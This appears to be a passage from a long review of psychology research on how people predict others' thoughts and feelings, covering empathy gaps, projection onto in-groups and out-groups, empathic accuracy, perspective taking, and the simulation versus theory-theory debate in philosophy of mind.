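For example, a man with an α of 0.4 would get $12 worth of enjoyment from a pizza when hungry and $2 worth when full. After a large lunch, he predicts that a pizza will be worth 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 2, or $8, to him when he is hungry that evening. When he is hungry, he predicts that it will be worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 12, or $6, after a large meal. He knows that hunger makes pizza better, but in both cases he underestimates how much.

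Read and van Leeuwen's study of office workers fits this pattern. The workers chose a healthy or an unhealthy snack to receive a week later, either after lunch or late in the afternoon, when they were likely to be hungry.

| State when choosing | Chose unhealthy snack for a hungry time | Chose unhealthy snack for a full time |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 78% | 42% |
| Full | 56% | 26% |

If the workers' true preferences are the ones they stated when their present and future states matched, hunger raises the share who want an unhealthy snack from 26% to 78%. Hungry workers choosing for a time when they would be full should then have picked one 26% of the time, but they did so 42% of the time, which implies an α of about 0.3. The α for full workers choosing for a time when they would be hungry is about 0.4. These values are rough, because the formula describes how much people enjoy something,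 not how many people choose it.

The same calculation works for the mugs if owners and buyers predict each other as they would predict themselves. It gives an α of about 0.35 in Study 1 and 0.45 in Study 2. α is much higher for the chocolate and the highlighters, between about 0.8 and 1, so it is not a fixed feature of how people think about ownership. Van Boven and colleagues found larger dollar errors for chocolate than for highlighters, and took this as evidence that empathy gaps grow with emotion. But the endowment effect was also twice as large for chocolate. As a share of that effect, owners' errors were about the same for both products, and only buyers' errors were clearly larger for chocolate.

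The formula assumes that people get the direction of a change right. Noise is the one possible exception that Loewenstein and colleagues know of. People seem to expect to get used to it, but some studies suggest that it irritates them more over time.

The formula also covers slower changes, such as getting used to an illness. In one study, people who were not patients predicted that quality of life on long-term dialysis would be 0.39, on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 1 (perfect health). Dialysis patients rated their own lives at 0.56. Healthy people may picture the treatment as it would feel to someone who is not used to it. The difference grew when other researchers made the scale more precise, which suggests that it isn't just a result of patients using the scale differently.

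### Where projection stops

In the studies described so far, people had little reason to think they were predicting a different sort of person. Van Boven's owners and buyers, for example, were students in the same classes. People rely on themselves much less when they judge an out-group, a group they do not belong to. *Social Projection to Ingroups and Outgroups* (Robbins and Krueger, 2005) combined the results of earlier research on this. According to *They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me* (Riketta and Sacramento, 2008), the 48 studies gave an average correlation of .46 between how people described themselves and how they described their own group, compared with .13 for out-groups.

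Some of this difference is reasonable, because a person's own answer is a sample from her own group and only indirect evidence about another. Both correlations may also partly reflect a tendency to rate everyone favourably. Someone who describes herself and everybody else as honest and friendly will produce a positive correlation even if she isn't projecting. In their own experiments, Riketta and Sacramento took account of how favourable each trait was.

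They also found that cooperation between groups matters, as well as membership. In their first experiment, 49 students in Germany read about imaginary workgroups, and in the second, students judged psychology departments at two real universities. In both, students who learned that the two groups cooperated described the other group as more like themselves than did students who learned that the groups competed. In the second experiment, this was not because cooperation made the two groups seem more similar to each other.

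Groups may well differ in their traits and opinions, but there is less reason to expect them to differ in how they feel the cold. In *More Than Skin Deep*, Ed O'Brien and Phoebe Ellsworth (2012) tested whether people project even that feeling onto a political opponent. They describe the research in *Polar Opposites* (2012), published in The Jury Expert. In January 2011 they approached 120 students at the University of Michigan, half in the library and half at a bus stop outside, where the temperature averaged about −14°C. The students read about someone who takes a break from a political campaign to go hiking in winter and gets lost without food, water or extra clothes. For some students, the hiker was a left-wing Democrat who supported gay rights, and for others a right-wing Republican who opposed them. The students then said whether hunger, thirst or cold would be most unpleasant for the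 hiker.

In a second study, 141 students ate salty snacks, with or without a cup of water, before reading the same story. The table gives the percentage who named cold in the first study and thirst in the second.

| Student's own state | Hiker with similar politics | Hiker with opposing politics |
|---|---|---|
| Outdoors (cold) | 94% | 55% |
| Indoors | 57% | 63% |
| Snacks without water (thirst) | 71% | 37% |
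| Snacks with water | 20% | 26% |

Students who were cold or thirsty projected those feelings strongly onto a hiker who shared their politics, but not reliably onto one with opposing politics. Stereotypes do not easily explain this difference, since there is no common belief that Republicans or Democrats feel the cold less. Cold students who judged a hiker with opposing politics gave much the same answers as warm students, as if they were relying only on the story about the hiker.

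O'Brien and Ellsworth conclude that a difference in politics eliminates the effect of bodily states, which is a little stronger than their results support. Among students judging an opponent, the figure was still higher for those who were thirsty (37%) than for those who were not (26%). With roughly 35 students in each group, the real effect could be zero, or it could be 30 points. A later study, Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer's *Projection of visceral needs* (2017), supports the weaker claim that similarity matters. It found that thirsty people projected their thirst more onto someone who seemed similar to them, but only if they had not yet had a drink.

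The opposing politics may also have stopped only one form of projection. For *Conditional Projection*, Orhun and Urminsky (2013) surveyed American voters before the 2008 presidential election. Obama voters who liked McCain more than other Obama voters did also thought that McCain voters liked Obama more. Those who were most enthusiastic about Obama thought that McCain voters were more enthusiastic about McCain. These findings differ from Krueger's remark, quoted in the paper, that it is "as if people treat members of out-groups as members of different species".

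Suppose a woman rates Obama at 9 out of 10 and McCain at 4. Orhun and Urminsky argue that she assumes a McCain voter likes McCain about as much as she likes Obama, and dislikes Obama about as mildly as she dislikes McCain. If she projected her ratings directly, she would expect him to like Obama. The researchers found the same matching of attitudes in consumer choices, and when they changed people's ratings experimentally. So a researcher who asks only whether people think their opponents share their preferences may find no projection, even though people are still using themselves as a model of how someone supports a candidate.

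### Whether less projection means better predictions

None of this shows whether people predict an out-group better when they stop projecting. A correlation of .13 measures how closely people's descriptions of a group match their descriptions of themselves, not how accurate they are. O'Brien and Ellsworth write that students outdoors "overestimated" how much the cold bothered other people, but the hiker in their study was fictional, so there was no true figure to compare the estimates with.

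The answer should depend on how much the two groups have in common, and on what people base their predictions on instead of their own views. A woman who agrees with another group's majority on seven questions out of ten will get seven right by projecting, so she should stop only if she has information that would get her more than seven. If she assumes that the group always disagrees with her, she will get three. But if she agreed with the majority on only three questions, projecting would get three right, fewer than the five she could expect from tossing a coin.

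In earlier research, projection misled Hoch's business students about ordinary consumers, but it helped Dawes and Mulford's Oregon students predict students at Berkeley, whom they might well have regarded as an out-group. People in a dispute often exaggerate how much they disagree, so someone who stops projecting and relies on that exaggerated view may well predict less accurately than someone who never noticed that the groups differ.

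The accuracy of predictions about bodily states also depends on whether the predictor's state happens to match the other person's. A hiker lost in a Michigan winter is probably very cold. Students outdoors rated the cold felt by a like-minded hiker at 7.8 out of 10, and students indoors at 5.5, so being cold may have brought them closer to the truth, just as owning a mug brought agents closer to the owners' prices. Students who judged an opponent gave about 5.7 wherever they were, so being cold did not help them. But when students made thirsty by eating crisps read the same story, most said that a like-minded hiker would suffer more from thirst than from cold or hunger. Their own thirst had no bearing on what would trouble the hiker most, and students who judged an opponent largely avoided this mistake.

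## How accurate people are when they try to read one another

O'Brien and Ellsworth's lost hiker was fictional, so there was no way to check people's guesses about how cold he felt. Measuring accuracy requires a real person and a record of what that person thought and felt. In 1990, William Ickes and three colleagues published a method that provides both.

### Guessing what someone was thinking

*Empathic accuracy* (2016), a chapter on this research, defines empathic accuracy as accuracy about the specific content of another person's thoughts and feelings, so noticing that someone looks uneasy is not enough. Researchers measure it, the psychologist Judith Hall explains, by filming two people as they talk and then having each watch the recording alone. Each person first reports what they were thinking and feeling at particular moments, then guesses what the other was thinking and feeling at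 the moments the other marked. Empathic accuracy is measured by how closely the guesses match the other person's reports.

Suppose judges give a guess two points if it captures the reported thought, one if it comes close and none if it misses. If a man reports 20 thoughts, his partner can score at most 40 points, and a score of 100% would mean that she caught the gist of all 20. The chance level is harder to define than in a multiple-choice test, because there is no fixed list of thoughts to choose from, but it isn't zero. Strangers in a laboratory probably spend some of the time wondering what to say next, so somebody who guessed this at every moment would get a few points. A researcher can estimate the chance level by pairing each guess with a thought the man reported at some other moment and scoring the mismatched pairs.

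The method treats people's own reports as the truth. If the man reports a polite thought instead of an embarrassing one he had, a partner who guessed the embarrassing one gets no points.

People can also be accurate without seeing the other person. Rauers (2013) used smartphones to ask younger and older couples during their daily lives how their partners were feeling. When the partner was visibly present, younger adults judged more accurately than older ones. When the partner was absent, the difference disappeared, and both groups still did better than chance. Since they couldn't see or hear the partner, they had to rely on what they already knew, perhaps that she is usually tired on Monday evenings.

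### Trying harder to see the other side

A common piece of advice for understanding someone better is to imagine yourself in their place. Eyal, Steffel and Epley (2018), in *Perspective Mistaking*, tested this advice in 25 experiments. Beforehand, they described tests of interpersonal understanding to 336 online workers and asked whether people told to take the other person's perspective would do better or worse than people given no special instruction. About 68% expected the instruction to help, and 16% expected it to hurt.

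The first 15 experiments used strangers' faces, bodies and voices. Participants named the emotion in a photograph, chose one of four words to describe someone from a picture of their eyes, told genuine smiles from fake ones, or judged whether a person on video was lying. Some received written instructions to do this by "putting yourself into the other person's shoes as if you were that person". The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged when several experiments used the same test.

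| Test | Random guessing | No instruction | Perspective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion in a face | 25% | 79% | 75% |
| Emotion in a posture | 25% | 69% | 66% |
| State of mind from the eyes | 25% | 69% | 66% |
| Genuine or fake smile | 50% | 66% | 65% |
| Truth or lie | 50% | 49% | 48% |

When Eyal and colleagues combined the experiments, they found that the instruction had made people slightly but reliably less accurate, by 0.26 standard deviations. On the faces, this meant they got about one fewer photograph right out of 24. But only three of the 16 comparisons showed a significant loss. One showed a significant gain, on the same smile test that had produced the largest loss. The experiments are much better evidence that the instruction didn't help than that it did harm.

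Participants did try to follow the instruction to consider the other person's perspective. They took longer to answer and said they had tried harder to do so. In four of the experiments they also read the story about Vicki's violin, and the instruction made them less likely to expect Vicki to look in the place where they knew the violin was but she did not. The instruction therefore reduced their egocentric bias but did not make them better at reading faces.

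In the next nine experiments, people predicted the answers of someone they had met. Some pairs were couples, and others were strangers who had just had a short conversation. They predicted how much the other person would like bowling, a film poster, a painting or a sexist joke, or whether he or she would agree with statements such as "I would like to spend a year in London or Paris". The instruction again failed to help. It slightly increased the average size of people's errors and made no reliable difference to the number of exactly right predictions or to the correlation between predictions and answers.

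In one of the nine, MBA students acted out a performance appraisal in which a manager expected promotion and his boss had serious doubts. After talking for 20 minutes, each student estimated what the other thought the manager's chances were. Estimates were off by an average of 25 to 28 percentage points among students given the instruction and about 21 or 22 among those without it, although these differences could be due to chance. The instruction should have helped here, because the two sides saw the matter differently and relying less on their own view should have made their estimates more accurate.

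### Asking instead

Experiment 25 compared imagining the other person's view with asking for it. In each of 104 couples, who had been together for ten years on average, one partner predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Some could use any strategy they liked. Others spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were living it. The rest spent five minutes asking their partner about either all or half of the statements.

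| What predictors did first | Average miss | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever they liked | 1.46 points | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined the partner's day | 1.71 points | 4.0 | 13.5 |
| Asked about half the statements | 1.15–1.21 points | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Asked about all the statements | 0.88 points | 8.6 | 14.8 |

Someone choosing numbers at random would get about three exactly right. People who asked did much better, but even after hearing about every statement, they got fewer than half exactly right because they still had to turn answers like "yes, mostly" into numbers. Those who asked about half the statements improved only on that half.

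Unsurprisingly, people did better once they had heard the answers, but they did not seem to know it. Confidence ratings averaged between 6.7 and 7.6 out of 10 in every group and did not differ reliably between groups. Eyal and colleagues say that imagining the partner's day raised confidence while it lowered accuracy, but the rise in confidence was small enough to be due to chance.

Asking people about themselves is also less useful for predicting what they will do than for finding out what they think. Helzer's *Why and when peer prediction is superior to self-prediction* reports that peers often predict a person's future behaviour and achievements more accurately than the person does. Both sets of predictions correlate equally well with what happens, but people tend to be too optimistic about themselves. A student may sincerely say that she will start her essay on Monday, but her flatmate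 may make a better prediction by remembering what happened with the last essay.

### Whether the experiments were a fair test

The tests with photographs and videos gave people very little information about the other person's perspective. The smile videos showed models trained to use, or not use, the muscles involved in a genuine smile, so imagining how they felt was unlikely to help. Eyal and colleagues accept that participants knew nothing about these strangers or their situations, which is partly why they ran the later experiments.

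A different objection to the five-minute exercise in Experiment 25 is that imagining a partner's journey to work has little to do with whether he thinks the police should use whatever force is necessary, one of the opinions in the set. Participants also had to use the exercise "even if you think another strategy would be better", which may have kept them from using what they already knew about their partner, such as what he said in an argument about the police the week before.

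That objection does not apply to five of the earlier experiments, in which people were told to think carefully about the other person's personality, background and tastes. Average errors were larger with this instruction in all five, and significantly larger in three. In four of the five, people were predicting someone they had just met, and they may have relied too much on the little they knew. Someone who knows only that a stranger works in a museum might best predict her reaction to a painting by guessing that she'll feel much as other people do.

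The experiments have a more basic limit. People who were not given the instruction were also trying to work out what someone else thought, so the experiments compare extra effort with ordinary effort. A politician who has not considered voters' opinions at all might make better decisions if told to. Eyal and colleagues make this point, and their results do not conflict with it.

They also defend their choice of topics. Psychologists have often tested perspective taking between people they already knew disagreed, such as buyers and sellers. In these tests, anyone who assumes less agreement will score better, even if she understands nothing about the other side. To show insight, she would have to distinguish the issues on which the two sides disagree from those on which they agree. This is a good reason to include both kinds of issue, although people in real disputes may try perspective taking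 precisely when they have assumed too much agreement.

Other evidence is mixed. Eyal and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which people who took a partner's perspective were better than people who tried to empathise at telling generous partners from selfish ones. But the partners were hypothetical, and the researchers decided which ones counted as generous. In a set of negotiations, people who considered their opponent's perspective overestimated how selfish the opponent would be. A later review, *Through a looking glass darkly*, concludes that perspective taking is likely to improve accuracy only in very specific circumstances, and also recommends asking people directly. It shares the term "perspective getting" and its general position with *Perspective Mistaking*, so it adds little independent support.

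### Confidence and the usual answer

The couples who could use any strategy thought they had got 63% of their partners' answers exactly right, but they had got only 25%. *The overconfidence effect in social prediction* (Dunning, Griffin and colleagues, 1990) had found the same kind of error on an easier task, in which people chose between two answers.

In five studies, participants predicted how a particular fellow student would respond to hypothetical dilemmas, to situations set up in a laboratory, or to questions about everyday behaviour. They also gave the probability that each prediction was right. If people judge their own accuracy well, about 80% of the predictions they make with 80% confidence should come true. To test whether they meant the percentages they gave, participants in the fifth study could bet either on their prediction or on a game of chance. Someone who claims to be 80%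 sure but prefers to bet on a lottery with a 70% chance of winning is less sure than she claims.

Dunning and colleagues found that people were overconfident about every type of question, whether they had interviewed the other student or shared a room with him. *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* puts their overconfidence at roughly 10 to 15 per cent over more than 10,000 predictions. These predictions come from the same studies and a companion paper, and include some that people made about themselves.

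How much people overestimate their accuracy seems to depend on how hard the task is. In the experiments by Eyal and colleagues, people who judged faces slightly underestimated how many they had got right. People who judged lies did no better than chance but thought they had got more than six out of ten right. The couples' task was also hard, because they had to choose the exact point on a seven-point scale. If people have only a vague sense of how well they are doing, their confidence will stay moderate while their accuracy varies, so they will overestimate themselves most on the hardest tasks.

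Dunning and colleagues found that people were most likely to be overconfident when they predicted an unusual answer. If three quarters of students would return a lost wallet, the odds that any one of them would are 3 to 1. To justify predicting that a particular student would keep it, someone needs to know something about him that is more than three times as common among keepers as among returners. A vague impression that he is careless with money won't be enough. Without better information, the sensible prediction is that he would return it, because exceptions picked at random are usually wrong, as they were for the man guessing which films he and his wife disagreed about.

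Long acquaintance can widen the gap between confidence and accuracy. Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, studied dating couples and college roommates. People who had been in a relationship longer, or were more involved in it, tended to be more confident in their impressions of their partners, but they were not consistently more accurate about such things as a partner's sexual history or favourite activities.

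### One's own answer, the majority's and the partner's

To predict how someone will answer a question, a person can assume he will answer as she would, assume he will answer as most people would, or use what she knows about him. For strangers from the same population, arithmetic shows that the majority's answer is at least as good a guide as one's own.

Let p be the share of people who give the more common of two answers, so p is at least ½. Anybody who always predicts the common answer will be right with probability p. If everyone predicts her own answer instead, predictor and target agree when both give the common answer or both give the rare one. The probability of this is:

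p² + (1 − p)²

Because 1 − p is no larger than p, this sum is at most p² + p(1 − p), which equals p. If 70% of people like coriander, predicting that everybody likes it will be right 70% of the time, while projecting one's own taste will be right 58% of the time on average. Only people who dislike coriander predict less accurately by projecting, since those who like it make the same prediction either way.

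Projection can still be the better method for someone who doesn't know what most people think, or who is more like the person she is predicting than a random stranger would be. Hoch found that married people are often alike in this way. The results for the couples in Experiment 25 who could use any strategy they liked show how accurate they would have been if they had assumed their partners would answer as they did.

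| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with the partner's answers | Average miss |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor's own answers | .31 | 1.77 points |
| The predictor's actual guesses | .50 | 1.46 points |
| Guesses after asking about every statement (a separate group) | .81 | 0.88 points |

These people clearly knew more about their partners than they could have inferred from their own opinions. Their guesses correlated only .35 with their own answers. If we treat the three average correlations as though they described a single couple, the guesses still correlate about .44 with the partner's answers after controlling for the predictor's own answers. This figure is rough because the group included only about 20 couples.

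The table has no row for the average person's answers, so it cannot show how much of the couples' success came from knowing each other. Knowing what most people like can be enough to make fairly accurate predictions. In two earlier experiments, couples' predictions of how much their partners liked various activities correlated .64 and .68 with their partners' actual preferences. However, the activities included visiting family and doing the dishes, and a stranger could probably guess which of those the partner preferred.

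Strangers are a rough substitute for the missing row. In Experiment 23, couples and strangers who had just met predicted answers to almost the same opinion questions. Without any special instruction, the couples' predictions correlated .33 with the actual answers, and the strangers' only .07. The strangers knew as much as the couples about people in general but very little about the person in front of them. On these questions, knowing about people in general seems to have helped little, and the couples gained either from knowing their partners or from resembling them. Predictions based on the real average might have been more accurate than the strangers' predictions, though, because the strangers had to guess the average.

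Eyal and colleagues also tested what happens when people deliberately use themselves as a guide to others. In seven of the experiments on tastes and opinions, an extra group had to assume that the other person saw things exactly as they did. Their predictions moved much closer to their own answers but became only slightly less accurate, by 0.09 standard deviations, a difference that could be due to chance. In Experiment 3, however, people who consulted their own feelings were significantly worse at naming the emotion on a photographed face, perhaps because a viewer's feelings have little to do with a stranger's expression.

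How much people generally think about themselves seems to make little difference to how accurately they read others. Wundrack and Specht compared this tendency with scores on their film test, on which viewers got about three times as many answers right as they would have by guessing at random. People who focused more on themselves did better only if they also scored high on mindfulness, meaning awareness of what is happening in and around them. Self-focus, mindfulness and their combination explained only about 1% of the differences in accuracy.

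### Shared reactions and particular tastes

People predict each other's reactions best when they experience the same situation and most people respond to it similarly. Eyal and colleagues describe an experiment by Zhou, Majka and Epley in which participants guessed how another person had felt about a series of emotional pictures. Those who saw the pictures themselves were far more accurate than those who watched a video of the person's face as he looked at them. The participants who saw the pictures did not have to imagine his situation, and their own reactions were presumably a good guide to his. Participants nevertheless tended to overestimate how much they could learn from his face.

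Daniel Gilbert and three colleagues asked people to predict how they would feel about an event, using either details of the event or a report from a stranger who had already been through it. People expected the details to be more useful, but predicted better from the report. This is also evidence that people tend to react alike, because otherwise a stranger's reaction would not be a good guide to their own.

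When everyone reacts alike, the three ways of predicting an individual give the same answer. Someone who hates the smell of rotting fish can correctly predict a stranger's reaction from her own, from what most people would say, or from having once watched him open a bad tin, so her success is little evidence of how well she understands him. People differ more in their tastes and opinions, so the three methods can give different answers, and accuracy falls. When strangers were given no special instructions, the average correlation between their predictions and the truth was .40 for films, .35 for art, .19 for comic videos and .16 for jokes. Stereotypes may have raised even the figure for films, because the researchers had picked films aimed at either men or women.

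People can partly predict some choices that others have a reason to hide. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each decide whether to cooperate or to take advantage of the other, and each earns more by taking advantage, whatever the other does. In 1993, Robert Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan let people talk briefly before playing and asked them to predict each other's choices. The predictions were right more often than chance. Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) repeated the test three times, pooled all the replications they knew of, and confirmed the result. By contrast, participants could not tell truth from lies in clips of the sort where a stranger describes a childhood memory. Talking to the other player about a game they are both about to play may give people more clues than watching such a clip.

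Kenny and DePaulo (1993) reviewed research on whether people know what others think of them. They found that people know how others see them in general better than they know how any one person does. For example, a man may be right that his colleagues generally find him funny but have little idea which of them don't.

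## Whether the errors show that people simulate other minds

Philosophers have used people's mistakes about one another as evidence of how mindreading works. According to one theory, people simulate others by running their own minds on pretend inputs, and according to the other, they apply beliefs about how minds work. Either method could produce a correct prediction, but the two should produce different errors, so the errors are more useful as evidence. However, supporters of both theories have claimed that the errors favour their own view.

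### Beliefs that leak into a simulation

Goldman argues in *Simulating Minds* (2006) that if simulation theory is right, we should expect egocentric errors. As De Vignemont and Mercier explain in *Under influence* (2013), a simulator has to run her own decision-making on the other person's beliefs and desires while keeping out her own, which Goldman calls quarantine. She can never do this completely, so many of her own beliefs remain. Most do no harm because the other person shares them. The woman at the station and her brother both know that trains run on rails, for example. But if she fails to keep out her knowledge of the ticket hall, she will predict that he will go there.

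According to theory-theory, people predict others by applying beliefs about them, much as they predict where a ball will land by applying beliefs about balls. Somebody predicting the ball doesn't mix up her own location with the ball's, and it isn't obvious why her own beliefs would affect her prediction of what her brother will do. A theory-theorist can explain the errors by adding a rule that other people think as one does oneself. Goldman finds such a rule less plausible in adults than in children, and points out that adults make egocentric errors even in very simple situations. Keysar, Lin and Barr's listeners, for instance, hid an object in a bag and then thought the director was talking about it. De Vignemont and Mercier reply that these listeners may not have considered the director's mind at all, and may just have picked the object that best fitted his words.

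Wallin (2011), in *Is egocentric bias evidence for simulation theory*, rejects the claim that only simulation can explain egocentric bias. She argues that people use rules of thumb to read minds, and that their own beliefs are evidence of what others believe. A theory of other people can therefore include one's own opinion as data, much as Dawes treated a person's own choice as a sample of one. People make errors when they apply the rule where it doesn't hold. Wallin says that rationality theory, the view that people predict others by working out what it would be rational for them to think or do, can explain the errors in the same way.

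Her explanation suits the false consensus effect better than the curse of knowledge. A student who would wear the sign has some reason to think that others would, but one who has been told where the helicopter's shadow is has no such reason to think that classmates will spot it without help. To explain the second student's error, a theory-theorist has to say that the student kept using the rule after learning that it didn't apply. This is possible, since people do misuse rules of thumb. Goldman's account is also incomplete, because it can't be used to predict when quarantine will fail or how badly.

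One finding about children fits a leak better than a general rule that other people are like oneself. *Children Are Cursed* reports that three- to five-year-olds misjudged what another person knew only when the children knew more. The general rule would also have led them to think that a better-informed person was as ignorant as they were. A leak would explain the asymmetry, because knowledge that children don't have can't leak into their judgments of other people. But a theory-theorist could answer that children learn what gives people knowledge before they learn what leaves them without it.

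### A mistake that a simulator should not make

The philosophers Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols drew the opposite conclusion from a different set of errors. If people predict others by simulating them, any odd feature of human minds should show up in their predictions, even if they have never heard of it, because their own minds have it too. If they rely on a theory instead, their predictions should fail wherever the theory is wrong or incomplete.

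*Second Thoughts on Simulation* (Stich and Nichols, 1995) includes an example from Lee Ross, who also led the sandwich-board study. Ross and his colleagues gave people a short test and told them that they were unusually good, or unusually bad, at a task such as telling real suicide notes from fake ones. About an hour later, the researchers explained that the results were bogus. But when they asked people to predict how well they would do at the task, the predictions still matched the bogus results, an effect psychologists call belief perseverance.

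Suppose a student has to predict what someone who got a good result will say. If she simulates him, she should do the following:

1. She imagines taking the test and hearing that she did very well.
2. She lets her mind respond, so that within the pretence she comes to believe she has a talent for the task.
3. She imagines learning that the result was bogus.
4. She lets her mind respond again. Because it works like his, some of the belief should survive.
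5. She attributes the surviving belief to him and predicts that he will say he is good at the task.

She would get the right answer without knowing anything about belief perseverance. If she relied on a theory instead, she would probably assume that people drop a belief once they learn that the evidence for it was worthless, and get the wrong answer. When Stich and Nichols described the experiment to students who didn't know how it had come out, the students predicted the result wrongly more often than correctly.

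Stich and Nichols called this evidence anecdotal and later ran experiments with two colleagues. Their joint paper, *Varieties of Off-Line Simulation*, used a finding about office lotteries. People who had chosen their own $1 ticket wanted $8.67 on average to sell it back, while people who had been handed one wanted $1.96. Observers failed to predict this difference, so Nichols and colleagues concluded that the observers had not simulated the sellers.

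Other psychologists then tried four times to reproduce the difference between the sellers under the same conditions, and failed each time. Nichols and colleagues replied that these failures didn't matter, because a simulator who watches a film of the sellers should correctly predict what they do, whatever it is. That is true, but observers who predict no difference are wrong only if the sellers really do differ.

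### Whether the simulation had the wrong inputs

Goldman replied in *In defense of the simulation theory* (1992), although he agreed with Stich and Nichols that the two theories were the only serious candidates. The usual defence was that people had simulated correctly but with the wrong inputs. The psychologist Paul Harris made this case in detail for belief perseverance. Ross's participants trusted their results for about an hour before learning that the results were bogus. A student who hears about the experiment learns of the results and that they were bogus at the same time, so she never trusts them. Her simulation therefore leaves out the participants' initial trust, which makes her prediction wrong.

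Another of Ross's findings supports Harris. People who watched a participant receive the false result and then watched the experimenter explain the deception still believed she had the talent. Seeing events in order therefore seems to affect people in a way that a summary does not.

Harris's explanation is testable. Stich and Nichols gave a handful of students the two pieces of information separately, and most still predicted wrongly. They also cite a 1973 study by Günter Bierbrauer, based on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. Milgram's experimenter told people to give another participant what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks, and many more obeyed to the end than people expect. Bierbrauer's observers watched an exact re-enactment of one person obeying to the end, but they still greatly underestimated others' obedience, even when they had acted out the part themselves.

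Role-play is better evidence than a classroom anecdote, but somebody acting a part knows that nobody will be hurt and that she can stop. She may have all the facts right and still not feel the pressure, and the experiments on empathy gaps suggest that this matters. A defender of simulation can therefore say that the simulation failed because she was too calm, even though its inputs were correct.

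Stich and Nichols object that such defences could make the theory untestable. Pretend inputs always differ somehow from real ones, so a defender can explain away any failure after the fact. And if small differences spoil a simulation, it is hard to see why everyday predictions usually succeed. Defenders should therefore say in advance which differences matter, as Harris did.

The philosopher Jane Heal argued instead that simulation mainly covers the way one thought leads intelligibly to another, as when a person draws a conclusion from what she believes. Holding on to a discredited test result is irrational, so on her view failing to predict that people do this doesn't count against simulation. Stich and Nichols respond to her at length in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*. Heal's restriction protects the theory from most of their examples, but it means simulation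 no longer explains how people predict one another's irrational behaviour.

### Beads in a bag and blame in a marriage

In *Against simulation*, Saxe (2005) looked for errors that wrong inputs could not explain. Her main target was a strong version of simulation theory, popular among neuroscientists, in which people understand others through an automatic inner "resonance". She accepts that simulation easily explains the curse of knowledge, because people who forget to set aside what they know have used the wrong input. But other errors go in a direction that this kind of wrong input cannot explain.

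She compares mindreading to predicting where a rubber ring will land after it shoots off the end of a spiral waterslide. Many people draw a curved path through the air, but the ring would go straight on. Someone who tested the question with a small model of the slide might also make mistakes, but these would fall on both sides of the correct answer. Errors that are all in the same direction suggest a false belief about how things move.

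Ted Ruffman found a similar pattern in four-year-olds. A child and an adult sat in front of two dishes, one holding red and green beads and the other only yellow beads. Both watched as a covered bead was moved from the red-and-green dish into a bag, but only the child knew that it was green. The child was then asked what colour the adult thought it was. A child who simulated the adult correctly should have said that he didn't know, while one who failed to set aside her own knowledge should have said green. Children overwhelmingly said red, and none said yellow. Saxe concludes that they were applying a false rule, that a person who doesn't know something must be wrong about it.

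A defender of simulation could say that the child tried to keep her own belief out of the simulation, ruled out green, and was left with red. But to choose that input, she must have had some idea of how ignorance affects a person's beliefs. Saxe argues that simulation theory has to explain why the inputs are wrong in this particular way, and that the obvious explanation is that the child relies partly on a theory of how minds work.

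Stich and Nichols originally relied on an experiment in which young children drew a simple inference themselves but denied that another child could draw it. They withdrew the argument in 1995, after critics pointed out serious problems with the results.

Saxe's best example from adults is a 1999 study by Justin Kruger and Thomas Gilovich. Husbands and wives separately rated how often they were responsible for good and bad events in their marriage, then predicted how their spouse would answer. They generally claimed about as much responsibility for the bad events as for the good ones, but predicted that their spouse would claim more of the credit and less of the blame. Students who did not know the couples expected an even stronger bias.

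These husbands and wives had just answered the same questions about the same marriage, so it is hard to attribute their errors to the wrong inputs to a simulation. They would have been more accurate if they had assumed that their spouse would answer as they had. Instead, they seem to have relied on a common belief that other people are self-serving. Saxe notes that in other situations people overestimate how rational others are. This makes it even harder to explain both kinds of error as faults in a simulation.

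*Defending simulation theory against the argument from error* argues that simulation can explain the systematic errors of children and adults. Even if it can, an account in which people use their beliefs about minds to choose the inputs to the simulation is no longer a pure simulation theory.

### Using both methods

Jason Mitchell replied to Saxe in 2005 that people use both methods. Evidence that they apply a theory to some problems does not show that they never simulate. Few people now defend a pure version of either account, and Goldman himself accepts that people may use a theory to help choose the inputs for a simulation.

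People might combine simulation and theory in two ways. They might simulate in some situations and theorise in others. This fits Tamir and Mitchell's response times, which suggested that people adjusted from themselves only when judging someone similar. Saxe prefers an account in which people use both methods on the same problem. They use a theory to decide which of their own beliefs to change, and the theory also limits how they expect the other person to reason. Saxe thinks this account could explain all the errors but lacks the simplicity that made simulation attractive, because it requires people to have a theory of minds as well.

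In a 2003 book, Nichols and Stich partly accepted simulation. They observed that people are good at predicting what others will infer from evidence, but bad at predicting biased decisions or visual illusions. They therefore presumed that simulation produces the accurate predictions and something else produces the inaccurate ones. Saxe disagrees because a correct prediction can also come from a theory, since rules of thumb survive by usually giving the right answer. For example, someone could predict that a hungry man will eat his lunch either by simulating him or by applying a theory.

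Stich and Nichols had already accepted in 1995 that people use one simple kind of simulation. A man who wants to predict whom his wife will name as the third President of the United States first asks himself who it was, then assumes that she will say the same. He may still use a theory to work out what she will do, given that belief. They were undecided about a second kind, in which people predict another person's reasoning by going through it themselves. If Sven believes that all Italians like pasta and learns that Maria is Italian, someone might conclude that Maria likes pasta and attribute that conclusion to Sven. They seriously doubted that people predict behaviour by running their own decision-making on pretend beliefs and desires.

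Both the false consensus effect and the curse of knowledge could arise when people answer a question for themselves and then attribute their answer to others. For example, a student can ask herself whether the hidden difference in a video clip is obvious and attribute her answer to her classmates without imagining herself in their place. Egocentric errors like hers show that people use themselves as a source of information, which Stich and Nichols never denied, but they do not show that people simulate decisions.

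### When another person's view leaks in

People sometimes make the opposite error, in which another person's view interferes with their own judgement. De Vignemont and Mercier call this altercentric bias. In a 2010 study by Dana Samson and colleagues, people saw a picture of a room with red discs on its walls and a figure who could see either all of the discs or only some. When people had to say how many discs they themselves could see, they were slower and made more mistakes if the figure could see fewer than they could.

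In another study that year, Ágnes Kovács and colleagues showed people films of a cartoon Smurf, a ball and a screen. When the screen came away at the end, people pressed a button if they saw the ball. They responded faster when they had expected the ball to be there, and just as fast when only the Smurf had reason to expect it.

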